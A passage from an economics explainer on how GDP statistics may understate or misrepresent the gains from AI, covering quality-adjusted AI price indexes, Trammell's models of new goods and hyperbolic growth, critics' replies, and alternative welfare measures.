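Some of the spread comes from the estimates covering different periods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers February 2024 to October 2026, and Korinek and McKelvey's estimate mostly reflects earlier years. The last row also assumes that buyers gain as much as if they all switched to the cheapest model with the same benchmark scores. Many buyers don't switch, because they trust a particular supplier or find that the cheap model does worse on their own work. The top row is too low, since it leaves out nearly all the improvement. The two hedonic estimates give the most sensible range for a price index, but they are also uncertain, and Zhu's 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 59 percent.

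Benchmarks are an unreliable measure of quality. Zhu found signs that answers to six of them may have leaked into models' training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated price of capability fell much more slowly under two of three statistical methods. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which even a correct ranking does not show.

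Users also care more about finished work than about tokens, and newer models tend to write longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that answers to benchmark questions get 2.2 times as long each year, which is why their index falls by 94 percent a year instead of 97. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for that test cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the most cost-effective.

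Official statistics are closer to the top row of the table. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment. Brookings points out that when firms add AI features to existing software at the same price, the gain in quality can go unrecorded. When firms build AI systems for their own use, statisticians often value those systems by what they cost to build, so a system that becomes twice as useful for the same money adds nothing to measured output.

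Zhu's two indexes differ by 0.44 a year in logarithms. If AI makes up 0.8 percent of GDP and official prices miss that whole difference, official figures understate GDP growth by roughly 0.35 percentage points a year. The true error is probably well below this, because an error in the price of an input cancels out of GDP as long as the price of the final product is right.

### How a new good can slow growth

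Measured growth can be low even if statisticians get every price right. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows this with two goods, which people value as follows:

*utility = log(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2*

At first only good 1 exists, and each extra unit of it is worth less the more people already have. In year 0, when people consume one unit of it, a new technology fully automates production and also makes good 2 possible. Each extra unit of good 2 is worth the same no matter how much people have. Productivity then grows by 30 percent a year in both goods. People put all the extra capacity into good 2, because another unit of it is worth more to them than another unit of good 1, and by year 14 they have about 66 units of good 2. After that, productivity grows by 100 percent a year in good 1 and stops growing in good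 2.

| Period | Growth of good 1 | Good 2 | GDP growth | GDP growth if good 2 had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | does not exist | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | none | rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | stays at 66 units | 1.5% | 100% |

Whenever the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves relative to good 2, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Weighting the 100 percent increase in quantity by that share gives the 1.5 percent.

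People are much better off with good 2, with a utility of 66 in year 14, compared with 4.2 if they had only good 1. From then on, utility rises by one unit a year in both cases, because the increase depends only on how fast good 1 grows. Measured growth is 1.5 percent with good 2 and 100 percent without it, even though people's lives improve at the same speed.

This problem arises because people's tastes for different goods change as they get richer. Real GDP tracks well-being reliably only if everyone has the same preferences and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every level of wealth. Economists call such preferences homothetic, and real people don't have them. A starving person, for example, spends a far larger share of income on food than a billionaire does. The problem is separate from the consumer surplus that GDP leaves out when a valuable product arrives cheap or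 free. Good 2 appears at a price at which nobody yet wants any, so its arrival creates no surplus for GDP to leave out.

Without those preferences, real GDP depends on the order of events. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in which the microwave and the iPhone arrived in a different order. Measured growth over the 75 years could differ between them. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives an example in which people first consume only food, whose output grows by 5 percent a year, and then discover string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent. GDP growth slows from 5 towards 1 percent as spending moves to music, and GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the string quartet.

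### When every good accelerates

*Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP*, another note by Trammell, describes an economy in which the output of every good speeds up without limit while GDP grows at a constant rate. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, works through a model of this kind. Goods stand in a queue, and productivity in good number n at time t is:

*productivity = 1 / (n − t)*

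It becomes infinite when t reaches n, and the good is then free. People value any quantity of a single good at no more than a fixed amount, so they keep moving on to the next goods. They spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within one period. A good's share of spending starts at zero, rises as the good becomes affordable, and returns to zero as it becomes free. Multiplying each good's share by its growth rate and summing the results gives GDP growth of 400 percent per period, forever.

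The time a good takes to go from its first sale to being free can be any length. If it takes 200 years, GDP grows by 2 percent a year. Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2025) likewise presents a theory of stable GDP growth in which a constant number of new goods appears each year.

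The same arithmetic limits what the model implies about AI. If AI cut the time a good takes to go from first sale to free from 200 years to 20, GDP growth would rise from 2 to 20 percent. Measured growth stays steady only if new goods keep moving through this process at the old speed, so a general acceleration of the economy would still raise it.

### Replies to Trammell

Jess Riedel replied to Trammell that the two-good example is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly. On this view, the result comes from the assumed preferences and has little to do with automation. People would have moved to good 2 eventually, so past growth remains a reasonable guide. Trammell accepts the comparison, but notes that people who raise Baumol's point about AI usually have in mind work that only humans can do, while in this example growth slows after machines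 can do everything. And if the technology that automates production also creates the new goods, we should expect both effects to arrive together.

Karthik Tadepalli suggested that new goods have tended to need a lot of labour, which is one reason they improve slowly. If AI creates goods that machines can make without labour, output of those goods could grow quickly, and spending on them would raise GDP growth. This seems the most useful of the replies, because economists could check it as new products appear.

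John Wentworth, quoted by another reader, argues that GDP curves mostly follow the goods that technology has not transformed. He favours valuing today's output at 1960 prices to see how strange the present would look from 1960. But old prices can produce absurd results. Riedel estimates that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. The world now makes around 10²¹ a year, which at that price would be worth 10²⁴ dollars, more than 30 billion times US GDP.

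Trammell does not conclude from this that growth will be slow. Trammell sees a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. If that does not happen, Trammell puts the middle half of the possibilities for peak growth after full automation between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. Together these estimates give even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is still close to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

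### What a low growth figure would mean

Suppose AI could do most work and GDP still grew by 3 percent a year. The gain from AI might be small, a bottleneck might be holding back output, or the index might be a poor guide to a large gain. Other data should look different in each case:

| | Small gain | Bottleneck | Large gain that GDP growth does not reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted prices of what AI makes | fall slowly | collapse | collapse |
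| Where spending moves | hardly anywhere | to familiar things that stay scarce, such as land or personal care | to products that did not exist before, or to better versions at the same price |
| What people would accept to go back to the old products | little | a moderate sum | a very large sum |

A bottleneck and a surge of new goods look alike in the first row, so what households buy is a better guide to which one is happening. A low growth figure would be broadly right if households spent most of their extra money on rent and nursing, but it could miss an enormous improvement if they spent it on treatments and entertainment that nobody could buy ten years earlier.

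Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to hide explosive growth. For true growth of 15 percent to be reported as 3 percent, statisticians would have to miss price falls of about 12 percent a year, averaged over everything people buy. That is more than three times the error Nordhaus found for light alone. The size of measurement errors does not limit Trammell's mechanism, which works even with perfect data.

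Besides watching the labour share, economists could trace each product through its supply chain to see how much of its price goes to owners and how much to workers, as Trammell suggests in the Epoch AI interview. For semiconductors, the split has stayed at about half and half. If the owners' share approached 100 percent, machines would be making chips almost without people, whatever the rate of GDP growth. But these data come out only every five years, which is too slow for tracking a sudden change.

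To measure the benefit to people directly, Trammell and Jones use what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Someone who pays $1,370 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk implicitly values their life at $13.7 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. People with better lives have more to lose, so this value should rise with anything that makes life better, including new goods:

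*growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate*

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives well-being growth of 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, or a sevenfold rise. Putting official consumption growth into a standard formula gives only a doubling. The method is too sensitive to errors to replace GDP, since an error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the result by one point a year. It also implies that well-being has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe.

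The best explanation for a low GDP growth figure in 2026 is that the gain from AI is small, because AI still does only a small part of the economy's work. If machines did most of that work, a small gain would no longer be a credible explanation, and a bottleneck or new goods would be a more likely cause.
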